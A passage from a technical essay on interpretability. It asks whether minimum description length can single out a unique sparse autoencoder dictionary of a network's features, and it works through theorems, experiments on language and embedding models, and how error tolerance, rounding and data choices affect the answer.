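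That lead of 500 bits depends on separate coding, and a joint code may remove it, as with the latent for "A and B". Suppose the 24,576 single directions in the earlier example were always active in fixed groups of three. The sender could transmit the list of groups once, in about 207,000 bits, and then name groups instead of directions. The support of each activation would then take 164 bits, the same as with blocks, and after about 620 activations the total saving would equal the length of the list.

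A joint code would hardly shorten the description of a shattered surface. If each surface has three latents and only one is active at a time, choosing 16 latents from 24,576 takes 189 bits. Choosing 16 surfaces from 8,192, and then one of three latents for each, also takes 189 bits.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues studied fall between these extremes. To find which latents belong together, they fitted an Ising model, which assigns a probability to every pattern of active latents based on how often each latent is active and how pairs of latents are linked. In one SAE, it recovered groups for colours, temperature and political bias without being given those categories. Such a model could also serve as a joint code, because probabilities determine code lengths. Nobody appears to have counted the bits this way, so it is unclear how much of the blocks' advantage would remain.

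Even if the saving remained under a joint code, it would not show that a block holds one concept. Three unrelated concepts that always appear together need only one label, just as a single three-dimensional concept does. Bhalla and colleagues warn that grouping latents by joint activity can cause the same confusion.

The formula for the coordinates also ignores the shape of a surface. It uses only their variances, so it gives the same length for points on a thin ring and for points filling a disk with the same variances. Slices can even give a shorter code than a block. For the circle of radius 1 and an error of 1%, the formula gives $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits for the two coordinates. Picking one of 18 slices takes only 4.2 bits, and the strength needs no further bits because it barely changes. The slices require 18 directions in the dictionary instead of two, but with enough data the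 shortest description of a thin ring under this code would still use single directions, even though the concept is one continuous angle.

Moving within a block gives better evidence that it is a unit. Fel and colleagues changed the coordinates of a "pretzel" block in the image generator SDXL and obtained different versions of a pretzel. In DINOv3, they found a block whose strength followed the amount of sunlight on a computer-rendered rabbit, cow and teapot. These are selected examples, and the DINOv3 result is a correlation, but both test what a block represents, which a bit count does not.

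### Language models and quadratic latents

The four-part count covers a vision model, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong structure for language or video. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison of blocks and single directions to models that control robots from images and instructions. Researchers have found evidence of multi-dimensional structure in language models, but apparently no one has made a comparable bit count for them.

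Some of that evidence comes from Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. An SAE latent measures how far an activation extends along one direction. A latent in a bilinear autoencoder can instead add up squared lengths along several directions:

$$z_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x})^2 .$$

When a latent has two perpendicular directions with equal weights, its value $z_i$ is constant around a circle, so one latent can detect the whole circle. A negative weight lets a latent respond to one pattern only when another is absent. The autoencoder reconstructs $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top$, the products of all pairs of numbers in the activation $\mathbf{x}$, instead of $\mathbf{x}$. These products are the same for $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$, so the method cannot distinguish opposite activations.

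Dooms and colleagues use description length to justify using quadratic latents. They want to measure the complexity of the latents themselves, without reference to data, and a quadratic latent is fully described by its directions and weights, which a sender could in principle list. With 10,000 shared directions, naming the five that a latent combines would take about 60 bits, plus the bits for the weights. But their experiments compare reconstruction error, number of dimensions and stability, and do not use total bits to choose between autoencoders.

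They trained three kinds of latents on the language model Qwen 3.5 (0.8B). "Atomic" latents use one direction each, "composite" latents combine a few, and "quadratic" latents combine them without restriction. Reconstruction improved in that order in every layer tested. About five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but the quadratic latents used far more. Low-dimensional concepts therefore appeared only when training required sparse combinations. The analyst limits the total number of connections and training determines how many each latent gets, whereas in Fel and colleagues' method the analyst gives every block the same size.

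Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. The individual latents of two autoencoders agreed by 15 to 50%, but the subspaces spanned by all their latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

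## Whether the shortest description singles out one dictionary

If the shortest description is to define a network's features, it should be unique, or any equally short descriptions should at least agree on the features. Uniqueness can fail in two ways. One activation may have several codes under a fixed dictionary, and several dictionaries may describe the same set of activations equally well.

### Two codes for one activation

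Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, and also $\mathbf{d}_3 = \mathbf{d}_2 - a\,\mathbf{d}_1$ for some positive number $a$. The activation $\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$ then has two codes:

$$\mathbf{x} = 1\cdot\mathbf{d}_1 + 1\cdot\mathbf{d}_2 = (1+a)\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 1\cdot\mathbf{d}_3 .$$

Both codes use two latents and leave no error, so they have the same L0 and squared error. SAEs usually fix the length of every direction at 1, which rescales the strength of latent 3 but doesn't remove the tie. The encoder produces one of the two codes, but another encoder trained for the same dictionary could produce the other. If latents 2 and 3 have different labels, the two codes explain the same activation differently.

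The description-length framework of Ayonrinde and colleagues gives a way to choose between the codes, because a common strength takes fewer bits than a rare one. Suppose latent 1 has strength 1 on 10% of tokens and strength $1+a$ on 1%, and latents 2 and 3 are equally common. Strength 1 takes 3.3 bits and strength $1+a$ takes 6.6, so the first code is shorter. Swapping the two frequencies makes the second code shorter, even though its strengths have the larger sum. Minimizing bits can therefore select a different code than minimizing the L1 penalty.

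Counting bits doesn't always favor one of the two codes. Under the simple bound $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, they have the same length whatever the strengths are. Under the more careful count, which adds up the entropy of each latent, they also have the same length if $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ only ever occur together at strength 1. An encoder can then use latents 1 and 2 every time, or latents 1 and 3 every time. Either way, two latents are on at a constant strength for the same fraction $p$ of inputs, so the total is $2H(p)$.

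The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the frequencies depend on which codes the encoder has been choosing. If it has never used latent 3, a code based on its past choices has no short string for that latent, so switching appears to require many bits. The fair comparison is between whole encoders. Suppose $\mathbf{d}_1$ occurs alone on 10% of inputs, $\mathbf{d}_2$ alone on another 10%, and both on 5%. An encoder that uses only latents 1 and 2 needs 1.22 bits per input. One that switches to latents 1 and 3 for the joint cases needs 1.50, because it must distinguish two strengths of latent 1 and record a third latent.

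A quick search of a public Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents for layer 16 of a Gemma 2 model, found three latents that roughly fit the pattern with $a = 0.01$. Automatic labels relate the first two to symbols and the third to expressing inability. This is weaker evidence than it looks that one activation can have two meanings, because such a small $a$ makes $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ nearly parallel. If $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are at right angles, the cosine similarity of $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ is 0.99995. Almost any latent could serve as $\mathbf{d}_1$, since it contributes only 1%. Strengths of 1 and 1.01 will usually round to the same value at 7 bits, so the shorter description would mostly be the one that uses whichever of $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ is more common.

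The example is better evidence that an SAE can contain near-duplicate latents with different labels. Both labels may be accurate, because the encoder has separate weights for each latent and can activate the two on different inputs.

### Dictionaries without ties

One can also avoid ties by restricting which dictionaries are allowed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, do this with a condition called the lower restricted isometry property. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions, each of length 1, and let $k$ be the largest number of latents that may be active at once. For some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, they require

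$$\|\mathbf{B}\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\| \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

The number $2k$ appears because the difference between two codes with $k$ active latents each has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If two such codes differ, the activations they produce differ by at least $\gamma$ times as much as the codes do.

The dictionary with $\mathbf{d}_3 = \mathbf{d}_2 - a\,\mathbf{d}_1$ fails for every $\gamma$ because $a\,\mathbf{d}_1 - \mathbf{d}_2 + \mathbf{d}_3 = 0$, so a nonzero $\mathbf{v}$ gives the zero vector. If the relation holds only approximately, as in Gemma Scope, the dictionary might pass, but only with $\gamma$ below about 0.007. A tiny error in the activation could then cause a change in the code 140 times as large.

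### The unique efficient dictionary

Peng and colleagues then consider the second kind of uniqueness. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary that meets this condition. The dictionary has $M$ directions, which they call atoms. At most $K$ atoms are active on any input, and their strengths are never negative. This assumption is a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions.

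They also assume richness, which means that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely relative to each other. More precisely, for any $K$ atoms, each input on which only those atoms are active gives a point in $K$-dimensional space whose coordinates are the atoms' strengths. No finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces through the origin can cover all these points.

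Their first theorem compares the atoms with any rival dictionary that meets the isometry condition and describes every activation exactly. The rival has $D$ latents and uses at most $k$ of them on any input.

| Rival dictionary | Can it describe every activation exactly? |
|---|---|
| any size, $k < K$ | no |
| $D = M$ and $k = K$ | only if it consists of the atoms themselves |
| $D < M$ and $k < 2K$ | no |
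| $D < M$ and $k \ge 2K$ | not ruled out |
| $D > M$ and $k \ge K$ | not ruled out |

Leaving out even one atom therefore means using at least twice as many directions on some input.

A rival dictionary with $D$ directions has only finitely many sets of $k$ directions, and each set spans a subspace. Together, these subspaces cover the activations of any group of $K$ atoms. By richness, finitely many subspaces can cover those activations only if at least one of them contains the group's whole span. That span has $K$ dimensions and the subspace containing it has at most $k$, so $k$ is at least $K$.

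If the rival dictionary has the same size and $k = K$, each group of atoms spans the same subspace as some group of rival directions. When two groups of atoms share a single atom, their subspaces intersect in the line through that atom. The subspaces of the corresponding rival groups must intersect in the same line, so the shared atom is one of the rival's directions.

The hard case is ruling out a smaller rival dictionary. Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival directions needed to write it. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is linearly independent, so it is linked to at least as many rival directions as it has atoms. Any group of up to $K$ atoms lies in the span of $k$ rival directions, so if $k$ is below $2K$, the group is linked to fewer than $2K$ directions. The new step is a lemma showing that these two facts about small groups are enough to give every atom a rival direction of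 its own, using Hall's theorem on when a complete matching exists. The rival therefore has at least $M$ directions, so it can't be smaller. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, reviewed the proofs themselves, and published a formal verification in the proof assistant Lean.

For almost every choice of atoms, a smaller dictionary does much worse than the factor of two suggests. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a rival that still has more than $n$ directions needs

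$$k \ge 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{M-D}{M}.$$

With $n = 3{,}072$, removing a tenth of the directions forces some input to use at least 309 of them.

### From active features to bits

Peng and colleagues call $k$ the "description length" of a dictionary, but $k$ is the maximum number of active features. It doesn't include the bits needed to encode their positions, their strengths or the dictionary itself. The theorem is therefore about a trade-off between size and sparsity, and extending it to the shortest message would require further argument.

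The model with two on/off features A and B does not contradict this result, because it fails the richness condition. A dictionary with latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" describes every activation exactly and meets the isometry condition, and when both features are on it uses one latent where a dictionary of A and B would use two. This works because on/off strengths put every activation on one of three lines, and the dictionary has a direction for each line. If the strengths of A and B varied freely, the activations would fill part of a plane, and no finite set of directions used one at a time could cover it.

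Richness is a strong requirement, though. When $K$ is at least 2, no real language model meets it exactly, because there are only finitely many texts of limited length, and a finite set of points always lies on finitely many lines. One can read richness as an idealization in which the strengths vary too much for any practical rival to list them. An analyst counting bits also rounds the strengths and allows some error, and both make listing easier.

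The theorem also relies partly on the isometry condition. Under this condition, if two latents may be active together, a dictionary can't contain A, B and the direction of their sum, because the three are linearly dependent. The theorem therefore excludes dictionaries with a separate "A and B" latent without showing that they are worse, and a bit count alone would not exclude them.

Counting the maximum departs furthest from measuring in bits. Peng and colleagues explain their result with a vocabulary game. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree by itself. They argue that this favors keeping "tree" and "sidewalk".

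When description length is measured in bits, the pressure toward combined words depends on how often trees appear alone. Suppose trees and sidewalks are either present or absent, with a tree beside a sidewalk on 10% of inputs, a tree alone on 0.1%, and a sidewalk never alone. Recording "tree" and "sidewalk" takes 0.94 bits per input, while recording "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" (a tree without a sidewalk) takes 0.48. Both vocabularies have two words and use at most two at a time, so Peng and colleagues' two measures cannot distinguish them. The ordinary words give the shorter description only when trees are more often alone than beside a sidewalk.

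### The recovery principle

Nobody knows the true number of atoms in a real network, and an SAE may have too few latents and always leaves some error. For such cases Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, which they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(D)$ be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the $D$ most common. An SAE with $D$ latents, the correct $K$ and an error within a constant factor of the best possible has a latent close to atom $i$ whenever

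$$p_i \ge C\,T(D).$$

As $D$ grows, $T(D)$ shrinks, so larger SAEs recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. The result requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that strengths are well spread out.

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $D$ or $M$, but is enormous. Following the proof with only eight atoms active per input gives a $C$ above $2^{600}$. No real SAE leaves out so little that the inequality could hold, so the theorem supports a qualitative expectation but guarantees nothing about the SAEs that people train. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in simulations their SAEs recovered far more atoms than it guarantees.

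They tested three predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 numbers) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 numbers). They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. The number of active latents rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest dictionary to 128 in the two largest. They matched two latents if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner.

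The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE have a match in every larger one. The table also gives matches between two Gemini SAEs of the same size that started from different random seeds.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in every larger SAE, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
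| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% is for SAEs with 4,096 latents, each compared with five larger ones. It is well above what we would expect if larger dictionaries only split broad latents into narrower ones. K-means, which divides data into clusters, does behave that way, and its clusters shrink steadily as their number increases. Common latents are also more likely to persist, as the principle predicts. But the SAEs with 32,768 latents have lower scores, even though they had only two larger SAEs to match.

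The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different datasets share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from datasets that draw on Wikipedia and one from datasets that don't. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match across a pair of collections. For principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% had a match, and typically about 1% did. This is a weak baseline, because components with similar variance can rotate freely when the data changes slightly.

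### A parent that disappears and comes back

The third prediction is that a broad feature lost to splitting into subtypes should return once the dictionary is large enough. An SAE with two latents to spare for pets does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat".

Peng and colleagues looked for this in word prefixes, place names and species. Average recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. The clearest example of a returning parent is the latent for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words that activated this latent.

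| Latents (most active at once) | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 (32) | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 (128) | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks like feature absorption, and the last row shows recovery. But the largest SAE also has four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that many public SAEs are too sparse. The example is therefore weak evidence that a larger dictionary alone recovers a parent feature.

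Even in theory, nested features are only partly unique. If a child atom with direction $\mathbf{a}_c$ never occurs without its parent $\mathbf{a}_p$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \lambda\mathbf{a}_p).$$

This is the tie from the beginning of the section, now between two dictionaries. In both, the same latents are active on the same inputs with the same error, but the child's direction differs. The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees recovery of when each feature is active, but not of its direction.

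Description length can help here. If the parent's strength $z_p$ is independent of the child's strength $z_c$, adding $\lambda z_c$ to $z_p$ never lowers the entropy and usually raises it, so the original direction gives the shorter code. If the parent tends to be weaker when the child is strong, the sum may vary less than $z_p$ does, and a direction with some of the parent subtracted could give the shorter code.

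### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion with SAEs for GPT-2. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones). Their experiments on moving latents between SAEs are relevant to completeness. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half that size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was much worse at reconstructing the activations where this latent was active.

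This much fits the recovery principle, which predicts that a larger SAE will add atoms that a smaller one lacked, but Leask and colleagues' test of atomicity challenges it. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 directions. About four of the meta-SAE's units, called meta-latents, were active for each original latent.

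A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. One for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and tried to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

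The decomposition is far from complete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists, and it could be an atom of its own. The four wrong candidates were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to reject them.

Peng and colleagues call such composites "molecules", meaning latents that mix several atoms, and expect them to break up when an SAE has enough latents and can use enough of them at once. In their Gemini SAEs, the directions for different prefixes starting with "a" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 at 32,768 latents and 0.008 at 131,072, so they had almost stopped sharing a component. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, the number of latents active at once (L0) stayed between 42 and 44 while the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents. Too few active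 latents could therefore explain why the larger SAEs still contained composites, but nobody seems to have repeated the meta-SAE experiment with a higher L0.

Meta-SAEs also affect how many bits it takes to send a dictionary. At 7 bits per number, a direction in GPT-2 small takes 5,376 bits. A rough version sent through the meta-SAE takes about 325 bits, of which 73 describe the four active meta-latents and 252 are the direction's share of the meta-dictionary. Most of that saving comes from the lower accuracy, since 768 independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance would need at least 448 bits at the same error. Still, 325 bits is less than 448, so a sender may be able to use fewer bits by building composite directions from shared parts. Counting the dictionary's bits would then do less to discourage combinations.

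### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE's latents are the network's features, the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights shouldn't affect which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. When the SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found seed dependence in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model truly uses.

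This conflicts less with Peng and colleagues' results than it seems to. In the Gemini SAEs, the share of latents matched across seeds falls from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grows, but the number of matched latents rises from 470 to 17,856. Thirty percent of a dictionary of 131,000 latents would be about 39,000 matched latents. The models and types of activation differ, so these figures don't form a single series, but they are compatible with larger dictionaries having more features in common across seeds, and the number of other features growing even faster.

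*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for such a core. For each latent, the researchers estimate the probability that a similar one appears in another training run. Across models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE types, the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the network's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

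The recovery principle explains this difference between common and rare latents. It does not explain another of Paulo and Belrose's findings, that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. It also does not determine the latents beyond the recovered atoms, and these latents could be the majority in an SAE with 131,000 latents.

A match between SAEs does not prove that a latent is an atom either, because a combination that is frequent in the text could appear in every SAE. Peng and colleagues also compared their largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron, using the correlation between latents' activity on the same texts. About 11,000 latents, or 8% of the dictionary, matched at a correlation of 0.7, including some for subjects as specific as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. As with Anthropic's two networks, some of this agreement could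 come from the text.

Seed dependence is also compatible with a single shortest description, because training stops at a good solution that may not be the best. Two seeds may give two imperfect dictionaries, one of which probably takes fewer bits, since an exact tie is unlikely. The more serious possibility is that very different dictionaries have almost the same length, as happened with Ramírez and Sapiro's photograph. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that suggests this could happen with SAEs, in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Those evaluations didn't measure description length, and apparently nobody has compared the description lengths of SAEs trained from different seeds.

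A bit count could help with a case in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, where some features occupied a small subspace instead of a single direction. SAEs found the same subspace with every seed but divided it into different latents.

Suppose a subspace has two dimensions, and a sender describes each point in it with two finely rounded coordinates, recorded separately. Rotating the axes doesn't change the information in the pair, so the code is shortest when the axes make the coordinates as close to independent as possible. If each point is a sum of two independent strengths along perpendicular directions, and at most one strength is normally distributed, a standard result from independent component analysis implies that only one pair of axes gives the shortest code. If both strengths are normally distributed with equal variance, or the points are spread evenly around a circle, every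 pair of axes gives the same length.

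## Choices that must be made before any description is shortest

A dictionary gives the shortest description only for a given set of activations, code and limit on error. Changing any of these can lead to a different dictionary, with broader or narrower latents.

### How much error to allow

A looser tolerance favours a coarser dictionary, as in the two-dimensional example with four or eight directions. The table compares two invented SAEs for activations of 768 numbers, on the assumption that each extra bit per strength cuts the rounding error to a quarter. If the error still exceeds the tolerance, the sender transmits a correction, and the leftover error is spread evenly over all 768 numbers.

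| | Coarse SAE | Fine SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Active per token | 20 | 40 |
| Error with unrounded strengths | 20% | 5% |
| Bits per token at a tolerance of 25% | 280 | 720 |
| Bits per token at a tolerance of 7% | about 910 | 760 |

The coarse SAE needs less than half as many bits at an error tolerance of 25%, but the fine one needs fewer at 7%. Their curves of bits against error cross somewhere in between, so neither is better at every tolerance. A reader raised this possibility in an online discussion of MDL-SAE. The framework's creators expected such crossings at a constant bit rate but had not tested for them rigorously.

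The bit count does not determine how much error a description may have. Fel and colleagues based their limit on what vision tasks need, but the limit for depth estimation was about half the limit for classification.

### What counts as error

The analyst also has to decide how to measure error. Squared error gives equal weight to errors of the same size in every direction, whether or not the network uses that direction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes two compression problems. In the first, a network's layer compresses its input, and distortion is the loss in task performance. In the second, an SAE compresses the layer's activations, and distortion is squared error. A description with low squared error can still cause a large loss in task performance.

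Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studies what squared error does not determine about a reconstruction. Deshpande's alternative is to test which properties a linear readout can still predict from the reconstruction. This involves fitting one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstruction, both with a penalty on large weights, and comparing their predictions.

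Two SAEs can have the same L0 and squared error and still differ by this measure. In Deshpande's two-dimensional example, one reconstruction distorts only the first coordinate and the other distorts only the second, so only the first reconstruction degrades a readout of the first coordinate.

The two measures also disagree about how much it matters to lose a direction. Let $s$ be the variation along a direction, in units set by the penalty on the readout's weights. Up to a constant factor, leaving that direction out adds

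$$s \ \text{ to the squared error, but } \ \left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 \ \text{ to the readout error.}$$

For $s = 1$, 10 and 100, the readout error is 0.25, 0.83 and 0.98. Losing the third direction is 100 times as bad as losing the first by squared error, but only about four times as bad by readout error, because extra variation does little to help a readout that can already pick up a direction easily.

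If the only limit is the number of directions kept, both measures still select the same ones, since both increase with $s$. The order can change when the analyst weights some readouts more heavily than others. In the simplest case, the direction with $s = 1$ takes priority over the one with $s = 100$ if its weight is more than about 3.9 times as large. Deshpande tried such weights on artificial data in which the features of interest varied only weakly. The median readout error for those features fell by 25%, with no observed increase in squared error.

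For GPT-2 small, he trained three pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents and about 31 active per token. He trained the first SAE in each pair to minimize squared error, and the second to minimize a mixture of squared error and readout error. The second had 10.6 to 11.4% less readout error, while squared error fell by less than half a percent. The second SAE was clearly better for about two thirds of randomly chosen readouts, and the first was better for about a tenth.

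However, the network doesn't use a readout refitted to the reconstruction, because its later layers are unchanged. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the new SAEs disturbed its predictions on ordinary text 1 to 2.6% less than ordinary SAEs. But on a test of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, GPT-2's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. In one pair of SAEs for another language model, small groups of latents from the new SAE were also slightly worse at predicting known concepts than those from the ordinary one.

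The tolerance can be set on squared error, readout error or the effect on the network's output, and an SAE can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Deshpande kept the width and sparsity fixed and did not measure description length, so his results don't show that a different measure of error would change the best number of latents. It seems likely that it would, because readout error penalizes the loss of weakly varying directions relatively more than squared error does, and a larger dictionary is one way to keep them.

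### How finely to round the strengths

Ayonrinde and colleagues round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, which sets the number of bits per strength. This number can determine whether giving a combination its own latent shortens the description. Features A and B from the earlier example are independent and each present on 10% of inputs, so they occur together on 1%. As on/off features, they took 0.938 bits per input with two latents and 0.954 with a third latent for "both".

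Suppose that the features also have strengths, and that the two strengths keep a fixed ratio whenever both features are present. In those cases, the dictionary with the third latent encodes one strength and the other dictionary encodes two, so the third latent saves 0.01 bits per input for each bit of precision. At 1 bit of precision, this saving is less than the extra 0.016 bits, so two latents give the shorter code. At 2 bits, the saving rises to 0.02 bits, and three latents give the shorter code.

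Finer rounding also favours wider and sparser dictionaries in general. Each active latent needs more bits to encode, while doubling the dictionary still adds only one bit to the code for its position. By the simple bound on code length, doubling the dictionary of 25,000 latents for GPT-2 shortens the code if L0 falls by more than 5.7% at 2 bits per strength, 4.4% at 7 bits or 3.2% at 16 bits.

MDL-SAE uses the same rounding step for every latent. A reader suggested giving each latent its own step, since the network might use only the presence of one latent but the exact strength of another. Counting entropy already handles some of these cases, because a latent that is always either off or at one fixed strength needs no bits for the strength. It doesn't handle a latent whose strength varies in ways that the network ignores.

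One can work out when separate precisions help. Let latent $i$ be active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, with strengths of variance $\sigma_i^2$ recorded at $b_i$ bits, and let $w_i$ be the harm done by a given error in its strength. The sender wants to minimize the number of bits for a given amount of harm:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i p_i b_i \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \sum_i p_i w_i \sigma_i^2\, 4^{-b_i} \ \text{ fixed.}$$

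The solution is $b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(w_i\sigma_i^2/\theta)$, with the same $\theta$ for all latents. The frequency $p_i$ does not appear because a latent uses bits and causes errors only when active. If all the $w_i$ are equal, which is roughly true under squared error when the directions are nearly at right angles, every latent should have the same rounding step.

Using a separate rounding step for each latent saves bits only if the analyst measures how much rounding errors harm the network's later behaviour. A latent whose errors do 16 times as much harm should get 2 more bits. If half of the 65 active latents in the GPT-2 SAE needed 1 bit and the others 7, the bound would fall from 1,405 to about 1,210 bits per token. The best dictionary could also change, because reducing L0 saves fewer bits when activation strengths take fewer bits to describe.

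### How much data shares the dictionary

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits for the dictionary when data is plentiful. For GPT-2, at 8 bits per entry, those bits come to

$$25{,}000 \times 768 \times 8 = 153.6 \text{ million.}$$

This adds 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens, which hardly matters, but 1,536 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, which is more than the code itself.

As a hypothetical example of the effect on granularity, suppose that doubling the dictionary lowers L0 from 65 to 60 at the same error, and doubling it again lowers L0 to 57. The table gives the bits per token, including each token's share of the dictionary.

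| Latents | L0 | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 65 | 1,558 | 1,420 | 1,405 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 1,664 | 1,387 | 1,357 |
| 100,000 | 57 | 1,960 | 1,407 | 1,346 |

The smallest dictionary gives the shortest description when there are a million tokens to describe, the middle one when there are ten million, and the largest when there are a billion. More data permits finer features, even though the network is the same in all three cases.

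The experiment with handwritten digits had far less data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at an assumed 5 bits per entry, a dictionary of 1,000 latents takes 3.9 million bits. Divided among 60,000 training images, that is about 65 bits per image, and a dictionary of 10,000 latents would take about 650. Ayonrinde and colleagues counted only the entropies of the latents, not the bits for the dictionary. Including those bits could move their minimum only towards narrower dictionaries, with smaller and more reusable parts.

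It isn't clear how much data the analyst should assume. An analyst could use the number of tokens in the network's training data, the number used to train the SAE, or the limit of unlimited data, where any finite dictionary adds nothing to the description length per token.

### Which inputs the data contain

The mix of inputs matters as well as their number. If a direction for GPT-2 saves 20 bits each time it is active, as assumed earlier for the one-layer model, it must be active about 300 times to be worth sending.

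In the corpus Anthropic used for its one-layer model, 0.13% of the tokens were in Arabic script. Ten million tokens from a similar corpus would include 13,000 in Arabic. A word that makes up one in 1,000 of those would appear 13 times, far too few for a latent of its own to shorten the description. In ten million tokens of Arabic text, the same word would appear 10,000 times, which is easily enough. The two corpora are the same size, and the network may represent the word in the same way on both.

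The data also determine which concepts an SAE merges. Mencattini and colleagues consider a case with three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents. One latent represents C, and the other can represent either B alone or A and B together. Representing A and B together gives the smaller error exactly when B appears more often with A than without it.

A and B need not be correlated for this to happen. Suppose each of the three concepts is independently present on 60% of inputs. Two latents that each represent one concept miss the third whenever it is present, so their average squared error is 0.6. With one latent for "A and B" and another for C, the error is 0.48, because the reconstruction is wrong only when exactly one of A and B is present. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that, in their simplified model, the only way to get less-mixed latents without increasing the error or the number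 of active latents is to change the training data. A bit count also depends on how often the concepts occur in that data.

The network's training text is a natural default dataset. But someone studying a rare behaviour would probably collect extra examples of it, and those examples would give that behaviour finer features than the default would.

### Which language the code uses

Information theory has a general result about how far the choice of language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. For any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

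$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c .$$

This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, as Grünwald recounts. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates it with LISP and Python. One can write a LISP interpreter in Python. Any LISP program placed after the interpreter does the same job in Python, so the shortest Python program is longer than the shortest LISP program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction.

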